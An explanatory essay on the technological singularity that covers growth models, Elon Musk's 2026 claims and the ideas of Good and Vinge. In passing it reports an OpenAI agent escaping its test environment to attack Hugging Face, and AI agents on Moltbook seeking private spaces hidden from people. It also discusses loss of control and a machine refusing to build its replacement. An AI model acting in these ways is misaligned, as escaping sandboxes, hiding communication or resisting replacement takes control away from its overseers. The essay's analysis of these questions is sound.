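# The technological singularity: what Elon Musk means by it, what it has meant in AI forecasting, and whether it can be tested

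## What does "singularity" claim about technology?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than people, changes the world so much that past experience can't predict what follows. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the 1950s, mostly as something years or decades away. In 2026, several heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk, said it had begun.

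Whether they are right depends on what "singularity" means. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and noted that some critics wanted to drop the term. Part of the confusion comes from the word itself, which writers on technology borrowed from mathematics and the physics of black holes.

### The mathematical singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value, often because the function grows without limit as it approaches that point. One example is 8/(8 − t), where t is the time in years. The function equals 1 at the start, 2 after four years, 4 after six, 8 after seven, and 16 after seven and a half. At t = 7.99, less than four days before the end of the eighth year, it equals 800. At t = 8 the formula divides by zero and has no value. Time continues into the ninth year, but the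 formula then gives negative numbers (−8 at the end of that year), which are meaningless for quantities such as computer speed or population size.

Writers on technology borrowed from this picture the idea of improvement that comes faster and faster towards a definite date, but hardly any borrowed the infinity. Sandberg's list includes "infinite progress", though he remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works on such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers typically believe that the equation stops matching the world some time before the singular date, because an influence that was too small to matter earlier becomes dominant. The equation may still describe the preceding years well. Biologists similarly use exponential growth to model young populations,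 knowing that overcrowding will end it.

### The black hole and its horizon

Physicists use "singularity" for a breakdown in the structure of space and time. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts one wherever enough matter collapses under its own weight. The path of an object that fell in would end after a finite time. The singularity lies inside a black hole, a region from which not even light can escape. The edge of that region is called the event horizon.

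A black hole's horizon and its singularity are different things in different places, and writers on technology have drawn on both. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* comes from a 1983 magazine column by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the idea its present name. Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which is the singularity rather than the horizon. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at such a point "our ability to predict the future would break down", which shows why the image is attractive.

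The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took the metaphor to refer to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which an outsider cannot see. Replying to a critic in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that densities at the event horizon are finite and that the metaphor has nothing to do with infinity. He also qualified the comparison, since physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without seeing it, and people might reason in the same way about life after a historical singularity.

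An event horizon hides what lies beyond it and also prevents anything that crosses it from coming back. Saying that society is "passing the event horizon" can therefore mean that nobody knows what comes next, that nobody can undo what has happened, or both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains that an astronaut who falls through a black hole's event horizon notices nothing unusual at the crossing. No local measurements, however precise, can locate the horizon, because its position depends on the black hole's whole future, including whatever falls in later. Anyone who announces that humanity has just crossed the horizon is therefore claiming to have detected something that nobody crossing a physical event horizon could detect.

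### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Most arguments about the singularity are partly arguments about the shape of a curve, and two shapes need separating.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, just over a million after twenty, and roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ after a hundred, but it is finite at every date. Exponential growth can also be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that pays 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

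In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks quickly enough for the formula to reach infinity at a definite date. Suppose the first doubling takes four years, the second two, the third one, the fourth six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, because 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 8. This is again the function 8/(8 − t).

| Years elapsed | Doubling every year | Doublings of 4, 2, 1, … years |
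|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 4 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 181 | 16 |
| 7.99 | 254 | 800 |
| 8 | 256 | no value |
| 10 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |

The exponential is far ahead for almost the whole period, and the hyperbola overtakes it less than twelve days before the end of year 8. So a quantity's size and how fast it seems to be growing don't show whether its growth is exponential or hyperbolic. Distinguishing them requires several successive doubling times and a way to tell whether they are getting shorter.

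In both cases, the level of the technology, A, grows at the rate kAʳ, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate at which A grows, so the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. (The example in the table has r = 2 and k = ⅛.) Any value of r above 1, even 1.01, eventually produces a singular date. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

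Ord retells a toy model from 1985, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, that shows why technology might have an r above 1. In the model, AI programs do all the research that makes computer chips faster, and they run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed therefore doubles the speed of research and halves the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the singular date falls at the end of year 4. Among other things, the model leaves out that further improvements get harder to find, factories take time to build, and physics limits chip speed.

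Felten sees no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and says that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The second claim looks too strong. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that human population growth rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and eventually to 1%, which shortened the doubling time from about 70,000 years to about 70.

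The population case also shows how such a curve ends. Heinz von Foerster fitted a hyperbola to the historical figures and obtained an infinite population in 2026, give or take a few years. The exact day, Friday 13 November, was mostly a joke, according to Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a blog essay on the history of growth. That day has passed, and the population is still finite. The formula could never have held to the end, partly because people cannot do more than double their numbers in each generation, even without hunger or disease, and a generation takes years.

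Ord generalises the point to AI. If each AI system helps to build the next, Ord calls the time between one system and the next the generation time. As long as the generation time stays above some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so no singular date can arise, however large the gain from each generation. Growth can still be very fast. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself once a year goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion in the fifth year. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. It eventually outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. Shrinking doubling times are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a mathematical singularity, and Ord concludes that such feedback is more likely to produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singular date.

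A steady exponential has no singular date, however fast it grows. People often think they see one because on an ordinary chart the line runs flat and then shoots upwards. Kevin Kelly argued in the online book The Technium that where this take-off appears depends on how the chart is drawn. On a chart of ten yearly doublings, it seems to come around year 8 or 9. If the same chart is extended to twenty years, the first ten years fit in the bottom thousandth of its height, and the take-off moves to year 18 or 19. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the curve becomes a straight line and the take-off disappears.

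Kurzweil accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but replied that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Three doublings from 10 million to 80 million, a decade or so later, changed far more. This is a fair reply, but if growth is exponential, the curve alone cannot date a singularity. The date has to come from some threshold, such as the day machines outperform human researchers, and anyone who names a date must say what the threshold is and why it matters.

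### The terms used of AI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, at about their level. Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems on the kinds of tests psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way.

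A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A system could qualify as AGI and still fall well short of this.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI building better AI, which in turn builds even better AI, with little human help. Ord extends the term to cases where people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon stop.

An *intelligence explosion* is the runaway rise in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement is supposed to cause. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Whether self-improvement would cause a runaway rise depends on the feedback described above, so evidence that AI helps build AI is not yet evidence of an explosion.

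*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems or the events those systems drive. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from governments and researchers and found no agreed one. The definitions differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than people or only sufficiently capable. Some also imply that the loss is permanent, or nearly so, while others allow that people could regain control.

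*Resolution criteria* are written rules that specify what observation, by what date, would make a forecast true or false. The forecast "Technology will change everything" has no such criteria. Von Foerster's formula nearly had them, because it gave a quantity that people count and a date on which to check it.

### Speed, foresight and control

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge called the event "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". These phrases make three separate claims, that change will be exponential, that people won't be able to control it, and that they can't foresee what comes after it.

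How fast is technology changing? This is a matter of measurement, and of whether doubling times are holding steady or shrinking.

The speed of technological change does not by itself determine whether people can foresee what follows. Felten estimates that the speed and capacity of computers doubled about 33 times in fifty years, a nearly ten-billion-fold gain, and did so regularly enough that engineers named the trend Moore's law. Few technologies have improved faster or more predictably. Yet people who could accurately forecast a chip's speed could infer little from it about how the chip would be used, and they predicted those uses poorly.

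Whether people can steer the technology is a separate question from whether its progress accelerates or can be predicted. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line and passes a fixed human level. Even without acceleration, people could end up unable to direct machines cleverer than themselves. Conversely, an AI system might make discoveries quickly and surprise its makers every month while they kept the ability to switch it off.

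## What has Elon Musk said about the singularity?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which merged early in 2026 with xAI, his AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Most of what Musk has written about the singularity is in posts of one or two sentences on X, the social network he owns. Many of these are replies, so readers have to infer what he meant from what he was replying to. A few long interviews help clarify his meaning.

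### From the horizon to the inside

*Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, says Musk was talking about the singularity at least as early as 2017. In 2025 Musk posted that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", comparing humanity's position to the boundary of a black hole.

By the first days of January 2026, Musk was saying that the singularity had already begun. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote on X that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk replied, "We have entered the Singularity." He also posted, "2026 is the year of the Singularity."

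Holz's remark is decent evidence that AI tools had become far more useful to someone who could already program. But it describes one person's output over one holiday, and a single jump in productivity fits almost any growth curve, including one that is about to flatten.

On 6 January the podcast Moonshots, hosted by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, published a conversation of nearly three hours with Musk. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, quoted him as calling the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". If the wording is right, this is the nearest he has come to a definition, and it covers irreversibility as well as speed. But it may be a paraphrase. In the transcript published by Singju Post (2026), Diamandis opens the episode by declaring that "we are living through the singularity", and a summary could easily mix his words with Musk's. The general claim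 that Musk thinks humanity is already in the singularity is better supported, since Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026) also attributes this view to him. Diamandis and his co-host recorded the conversation in December 2025, so Musk probably held this view before Holz's post prompted him to state it.

In that conversation, Musk was less optimistic than his host. When asked how to get "universal high income" (his term for abundance produced by machines and shared by everyone) instead of social unrest, he predicted both. He expected unrest because so much change at once would terrify people.

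Later that month he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reported the appearance under a present-tense headline, but the sentence it quotes is a forecast that AI might become smarter than any human within a year or two. Reporters were applying "singularity" to this forecast, although Musk was using the word for something he said had already begun.

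### Moltbook

At the end of January, the evidence changed from people using AI to AI programs talking to each other. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had built an AI agent, now called OpenClaw, that could manage a calendar, browse the web, shop, read files and send messages for its owner. These agents could post on a social network called Moltbook. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) describes agents swapping tips on automating Android phones, one complaining about its human, and one calling for private spaces where neither people nor the server could read what agents wrote.

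Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, reacted with "We're in the singularity", and Musk answered, "Yeah." On Saturday 31 January, Musk replied to a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, calling Moltbook "just the very early stages of the singularity". He added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

Ma reads this as an ominous warning, but the remark about the Sun suggests otherwise. In the Moonshots conversation, Musk had proposed measuring civilisation's progress by how much of the Sun's energy it captures, and had treated a millionth as a worthy goal. On that scale nearly all progress is still to come, which would explain "very early stages". Karpathy did give a fairly specific warning. He doubted that the agents were coordinating against people, but called the network "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale".

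Moltbook is weak evidence of a singularity on either reading. Ma notes that people may have written or prompted the most sensational posts. Even if agents wrote all of them unprompted, the network would show that many agents can be connected cheaply, not that they are smarter than people or improving at an increasing rate.

### What Musk said the word means

Musk explained the term in March, when he spoke by video to Diamandis's Abundance Summit (transcript in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk*, 2026). Diamandis asked whether democracy and modern institutions could keep up with AI. Musk answered that "it's called the singularity for a reason", which is that "it's hard to predict what happens". He then noted that Grok's logo depicts the halo of light around a black hole, and said it is hard to know what happens inside.

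Here Musk uses "singularity" to mean that the future is unpredictable, which is close to Vinge's "opaque wall across the future". His answer also dodged the question, which was about institutions, because he gave no view on whether they would hold. Nor did he treat the future as entirely unpredictable, since minutes earlier he had called a tenfold larger economy in ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction", barring a world war.

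Diamandis also asked whether AI was improving itself without human involvement. Musk said that "every successive model is built by the one before it", but that the process was not yet fully automated. Asked whether full automation would lead to a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that leaves little time to react, he replied that one was already under way. His evidence was that he went to sleep after one AI breakthrough and woke up to another.

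In most accounts, including Solomonoff's toy model, full automation causes runaway progress, but Musk placed runaway progress before full automation. Frequent news of breakthroughs is also poor evidence of runaway progress, because the number of announcements depends on how many companies work on AI and how eagerly they publicise results.

In the same interview, Musk described AI progress in a way that doesn't fit easily with runaway growth. He said a breakthrough follows an S-curve, in which gains start slowly, grow exponentially, become roughly linear and then tail off. For a while "it looks like it's just going to go to infinity", and then returns diminish until the next breakthrough starts another curve. A series of S-curves can add up to exponential or faster growth if breakthroughs are large and frequent enough, but it can also stall. Musk's description therefore leaves open whether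 progress is accelerating, because that depends on the size and spacing of the breakthroughs, for which he gave no figures.

### July: model releases, mathematics and a breach

In July Musk first pointed to the pace of releases, after AI companies had released four models in a single week. Releases are easy to count, but their timing is partly a commercial decision. Companies hurrying to match each other can release four models in a week even if none is a large advance.

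In his next post, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a list of recent AI advances, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The list included a breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes a fuller version from around the same time: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

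Unlike mathematical results, a break-out is evidence about how well an AI system is controlled rather than how able it is, since even a mediocre system could get out of a badly secured computer. Grouping the two makes the moment seem more significant.

The first sentence of the longer post is also much easier to accept than the second. Machines have been superhuman at many things, such as arithmetic and chess, for decades, and the list of those things changed in 2026.

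Musk made his clearest statement about control in an interview with The Economist that month. According to a forum summary by SmokingJoe, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, and compared the coming gap between AI and humans to that between humans and chimpanzees. He said the risk of catastrophe was above zero, having earlier estimated it at 10–20%, and called AI's momentum inexorable.

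Musk seems to use "singularity" for a period that starts while people are still in control and may end with them losing it. He said "we are in" the singularity, but also that people may lose control within ten years, which implies that they still have it. The word "inexorable" fits the point of no return that LaPresse reported. But he also proposed that competing AI companies examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release, which would be pointless if nothing people did now could affect the outcome.

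### 22 November and Tesla's "25 times"

On 21 November Tesla began sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to a first group of customers. The software steers, brakes and navigates under a driver's constant supervision. Tesla advertised a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations, and the next day Musk responded to that figure with "Welcome to the singularity". In a reply to Liv Boeree, who makes videos and podcasts about science and risk, he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Both quotes come from a news item by The Ticker, which srmanuel (2026) reposted on a forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*.

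In another post, Musk said that V15 deserved the name "superintelligence" because it drove better than human intelligence could, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*特斯拉FSD V15首批推送*, 2026).

*Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites Tesla's release notes, which credit a new vision encoder with improving the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. The vision encoder is the part of the software that turns camera images into a picture of the road, and a critical intervention is when the driver has to take over to avoid danger. The figure compares one version of Tesla's software with an earlier one, so it can't show that the software drives better than a person.

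Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla did not say how far the previous version drove between critical interventions, or under what conditions. Faisal reports an estimate by the electric-vehicle site Electrek that V15 would go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions. Dividing by 25 gives about 2,000 miles for the previous version. If that version had managed only 200 miles, the same 25-fold gain would bring V15 to 5,000.

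Interventions are also not the same as crashes, as 凤凰网 points out. Some drivers take over when the car would have coped, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Suppose V15 does need one critical intervention every 50,000 miles. Without supervision, the car would crash about once every 500,000 miles if one in ten of those interventions prevented a crash, and about once every 100,000 miles if half did. Without knowing that fraction, nobody can convert the intervention rate into a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers.

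For years, outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. Fortune (2025) described a public tracker for which volunteer Tesla drivers log problems from the car's touchscreen. Musk singled out the tracker as proof of progress but declined to share Tesla's internal data. The volunteers choose where and when they drive, and they decide for themselves which problems count as critical.

Tesla makes a more informative comparison on its *Article 39* page, which sets out safety studies of the supervised system. There it reports the rate of unsafe events as a ratio to the rate in a baseline group. One study of highway lane changes uses manually driven Teslas with active safety features as the baseline, so a ratio of 0.25 means 75% fewer events than in that group. Expressed this way, the V15 claim would be a ratio of 0.04, but with older software as the baseline instead of human drivers.

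V15 had also been with its first customers for only about a day, hardly long enough to produce a record of rare dangerous events. Musk had made similar claims about earlier versions. Lee, a reporter for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, recalls that in November 2023 Musk called supervised FSD "much safer" than human drivers and expected version 12 to far exceed human safety even without supervision. By April 2026 he was promising that V15 would do so.

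The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, mocked the superintelligence claim by saying that there were not even fully self-driving cars yet, according to Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu-language newspaper. This proves little about AI in general, because a system can be hopeless at driving and brilliant at mathematics. It does undercut the word "unequivocal", since a car that still needs a licensed adult watching the road is weak evidence of superintelligence.

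### Mathematics again

Six days later, Musk responded to stronger evidence, a video on X that charted solutions to mathematical problems since 1880. Its maker asked whether the singularity had arrived, and Musk replied, "Yes." RT en Español's *Elon Musk coincide* (2026) reports that the video showed 333 problems solved in that period, 149 of them (45%) in 2026.

The count depends on which problems the maker chose to list, and it treats them as equally important. But it does record change over time, which Holz's holiday and the 25-fold figure do not. One extraordinary year shows a leap, but it doesn't yet show that the doubling time is shrinking.

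Musk spelled out his argument from mathematics in an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool, released on Sunday 6 December. According to *马斯克抛出六大预言* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he said that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that people had failed to settle since 1859. He reasoned that superintelligence must already exist, because AI had done what people couldn't.

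An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is impressive, but it isn't enough to establish superintelligence. It shows that AI can surpass mathematicians on one of their hardest problems, but leaves open whether the same systems can run a company or a kitchen. Musk reasoned about V15 in the same way, inferring that superintelligence exists from one thing a machine does better than people. He is in effect using "superintelligence" to mean superhuman ability at something important, which is a lower bar than the usual one.

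He also told Pool that AI had been improving itself for some time and that each cycle of improvement was taking less time than the last. This is his closest statement to the theory of an intelligence explosion, because shrinking cycles could make growth faster than exponential. He did not say how long the cycles were. He then compared superintelligence to a supersonic tsunami, which moves too fast for anyone to react, suggesting that people may be unable to control AI that advances so quickly.

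| Date | What Musk pointed to | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2026 | A programmer's output over the holidays | Usefulness of AI tools |
| 31 January | AI agents posting to each other | Number and connection of agents |
| March | Daily breakthroughs, models helping to build models | Speed, partial self-improvement |
| July | Four model releases in a week | Pace of releases |
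| Late July | Mathematical results and a security breach | Ability, control |
| 22 November | Fewer critical interventions in Teslas | One product against its predecessor |
| 28 November | Count of solved mathematical problems | Speed and ability in one field |
| 6 December | The Riemann hypothesis, shorter cycles of self-improvement | Ability, acceleration |

The evidence improved over the year, except for the driving software, but Musk's conclusion was the same as in January. He had already said then that the singularity had begun, so none of the later events could have persuaded him.

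### Musk's interests

Musk would gain a lot if investors came to share this view. Fortune (2026) put his wealth at about $681 billion in January and reported his goal that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, should make up 80% of the company's value, despite repeated production delays. Musk told Diamandis in March that his wealth is mostly a percentage of the companies he built. The Moonshots episode came out as xAI was closing a $20 billion funding round. Optimus uses the same vision encoder as V15, so a claim that V15 is superintelligent also makes the robot seem more capable. Musk was also promoting something his companies are trying to sell when he told Pool that "superintelligence robots" were the only way for the United States to avoid bankruptcy (Welch, 2026, *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*).

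Marcus infers that the talk is hype. He writes that outlandish claims are practically part of a modern chief executive's job, and that as far as he knows, none of the executives who announce the singularity has defined it. The second point is slightly too strong, given Musk's "hard to predict" remark in March. But Marcus is still mostly right, because that remark sets no threshold and people have always found the future hard to predict.

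One reply is that Musk voiced fears about AI long before he owned an AI company. In 2014, he warned that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon" (Fortune, 2023). That was before he helped found OpenAI, then a non-profit, in 2015 and launched xAI in 2023, so the warning is hard to explain as a sales pitch.

The reply is good evidence that Musk sincerely believes AI will be enormously powerful, but much weaker evidence that he is right about the timing. His tone has since changed. In March he told Diamandis, "I've just decided to be more optimistic," having perhaps dwelt too much on the negative. He put the chance of a great future at about 80%.

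Several of Musk's examples did not promote his own products. Moltbook came from an independent developer, and the Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's models. In March he conceded that xAI was behind its competitors at coding, the skill that had prompted his reply to Holz. He still had a financial interest, since excitement about AI in general helps anyone who owns a large share of an AI company, but these examples are evidence against reading every post as promotion. The exception is the V15 post, in which Musk praised his own company's product based on a figure that only the company could check.

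## What did the authors who introduced the idea mean?

Musk's various uses of "singularity" all have precedents. A 1958 obituary used the word for accelerating technological change. By the 1980s the novelist Vernor Vinge was using it for the creation of minds greater than human, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated it to 2045. The statistician I. J. Good, who never used the word, made the argument that connects these uses.

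Parts of the idea are older. In the 1790s the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, expected discoveries to improve education and scientific instruments, which would then bring further discoveries sooner. In John W. Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines design their own successors. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by the computing pioneer Alan Turing that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Turing's worry did not require accelerating progress, and he said people would "feel greatly humbled" even if they kept control "by turning off the power at strategic moments".

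### Ulam and von Neumann

The mathematician John von Neumann helped create game theory and the electronic computer. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

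The passage is about human values. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's fear that people might lose interest in abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The passage mentions neither computers nor intelligence, although Ulam describes elsewhere in the obituary the theory of automata that von Neumann was working on towards the end of his life.

It is also unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann chose the phrase "essential singularity". Vinge later wrote that Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann, but Ulam reports only what their conversation "centered on". In mathematics, the function 8/(8 − t) has a kind of singularity called a pole, where it grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function instead takes almost every possible value within any distance of the point, however small. That would be a good image of unpredictability, but nothing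 in the obituary shows that Ulam had the technical meaning in mind.

Ulam gave no date and no cause beyond technology in general, and he wrote only of the "appearance" of approaching a singularity. In the same obituary, he wrote that von Neumann had thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War and had been wrong.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War and talked with him about intelligent machines, according to Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more, one with that of the baby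 Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

At that point, Good expected "explosive" development in science, which he defined as development far faster than any before. For example, medicine might make giant strides every month. Development can meet this definition without being infinitely fast or continuing to accelerate.

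Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the stages into a general argument. Much of the paper is about how brains work and how to build the machine, most likely from "vast artificial neural circuitry". The argument for an explosion takes up a single paragraph:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
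2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

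The third step is plausible. If people built the machine, and it is much better than they are at building machines, it should be able to improve on their work, unless they had already reached the limit of what anyone can build.

The fourth step needs a premise that Good left out, that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, the next 150, the next 175 and the next 187.5, so that each gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, yet none reaches 200. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Finding out whether real gains shrink in this way requires measurement.

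In 1962 Good considered whether machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, leaving machines able to translate languages and write music and poetry quickly but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a successor that would replace it, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

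The argument also depends on someone building the first machine. B. V. Bowden, another computing pioneer, saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good agreed that stopping at ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but replied that for twice the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century, a forecast included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

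That collection ends the sentence about the last invention at "need ever make" and leaves out the condition about docility. Without the condition, the statement reads as a promise. Barrat says that people who quote the paragraph almost always leave it out. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* prints the paragraph in full and includes the remark that follows, where Good calls it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

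The condition is also harder to satisfy than it looks, because people would have to rely on the machine to tell them how to control it. They could trust its instructions only if it were docile enough to give honest ones, and in that case they would already have solved much of the problem.

Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat later obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. In his 1962 essay, he had proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, in case several came into conflict, but by 1998 he no longer seemed to expect anyone to manage the rivalry.

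### Vinge's first version

Good described a process that Vinge later named and from which he drew a conclusion about knowledge. Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor in San Diego until 2000, when he left to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In an interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the January 1983 *Omni* magazine column, which made the comparison to the centre of a black hole, "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

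In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He started from a practical problem for novelists. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that readers could still understand the world.

In the later interview, Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, as Ulam had reported it. Both men expected technology to make the future unknowable. Vinge understood von Neumann's reason to be how advanced technology would become. His own reason was that technology would create something smarter than people, and people could not know where it would lead once the creative impetus no longer came from them.

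This is a good reason to doubt detailed predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt all predictions. A beginner can't predict a chess grandmaster's moves, because that would take a grandmaster's skill, but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Similarly, people might be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would achieve without being able to follow its reasoning, especially if they knew its goals.

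### The 1993 essay

Vinge (1993) expanded the column into a paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

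He saw four ways in which it might come about:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human mind.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", or building on human minds through networks and interfaces, was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

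If the pair could already outscore anyone and the human era had not ended, then superhuman test results are not enough for a singularity, and Vinge never said what would be.

Vinge explained why greater intelligence would speed up progress by comparing it with the arrival of humans. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring an equally large change, and could create still more intelligent minds in ever shorter times.

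The comparison makes a large change plausible but doesn't show how fast it would happen. Vinge called the change "an exponential runaway", but if improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, growth would normally be faster than exponential. He seems to have used "exponential" loosely, to mean very fast.

Vinge defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...". He claimed that past experience would stop being a guide at all, which goes further than Musk's remark in March 2026 that it is hard to predict what happens. Many things are hard to predict even though our models of them still work. For example, people know roughly how often earthquakes strike a region, but not when the next one will come.

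Vinge did not keep to this himself. The last part of the essay describes what much greater minds would be like. They would communicate at varying speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. They would also copy and merge parts of themselves, which would weaken the idea of a separate self. If Vinge could reason about such things in 1993, some models should still apply after the transition.

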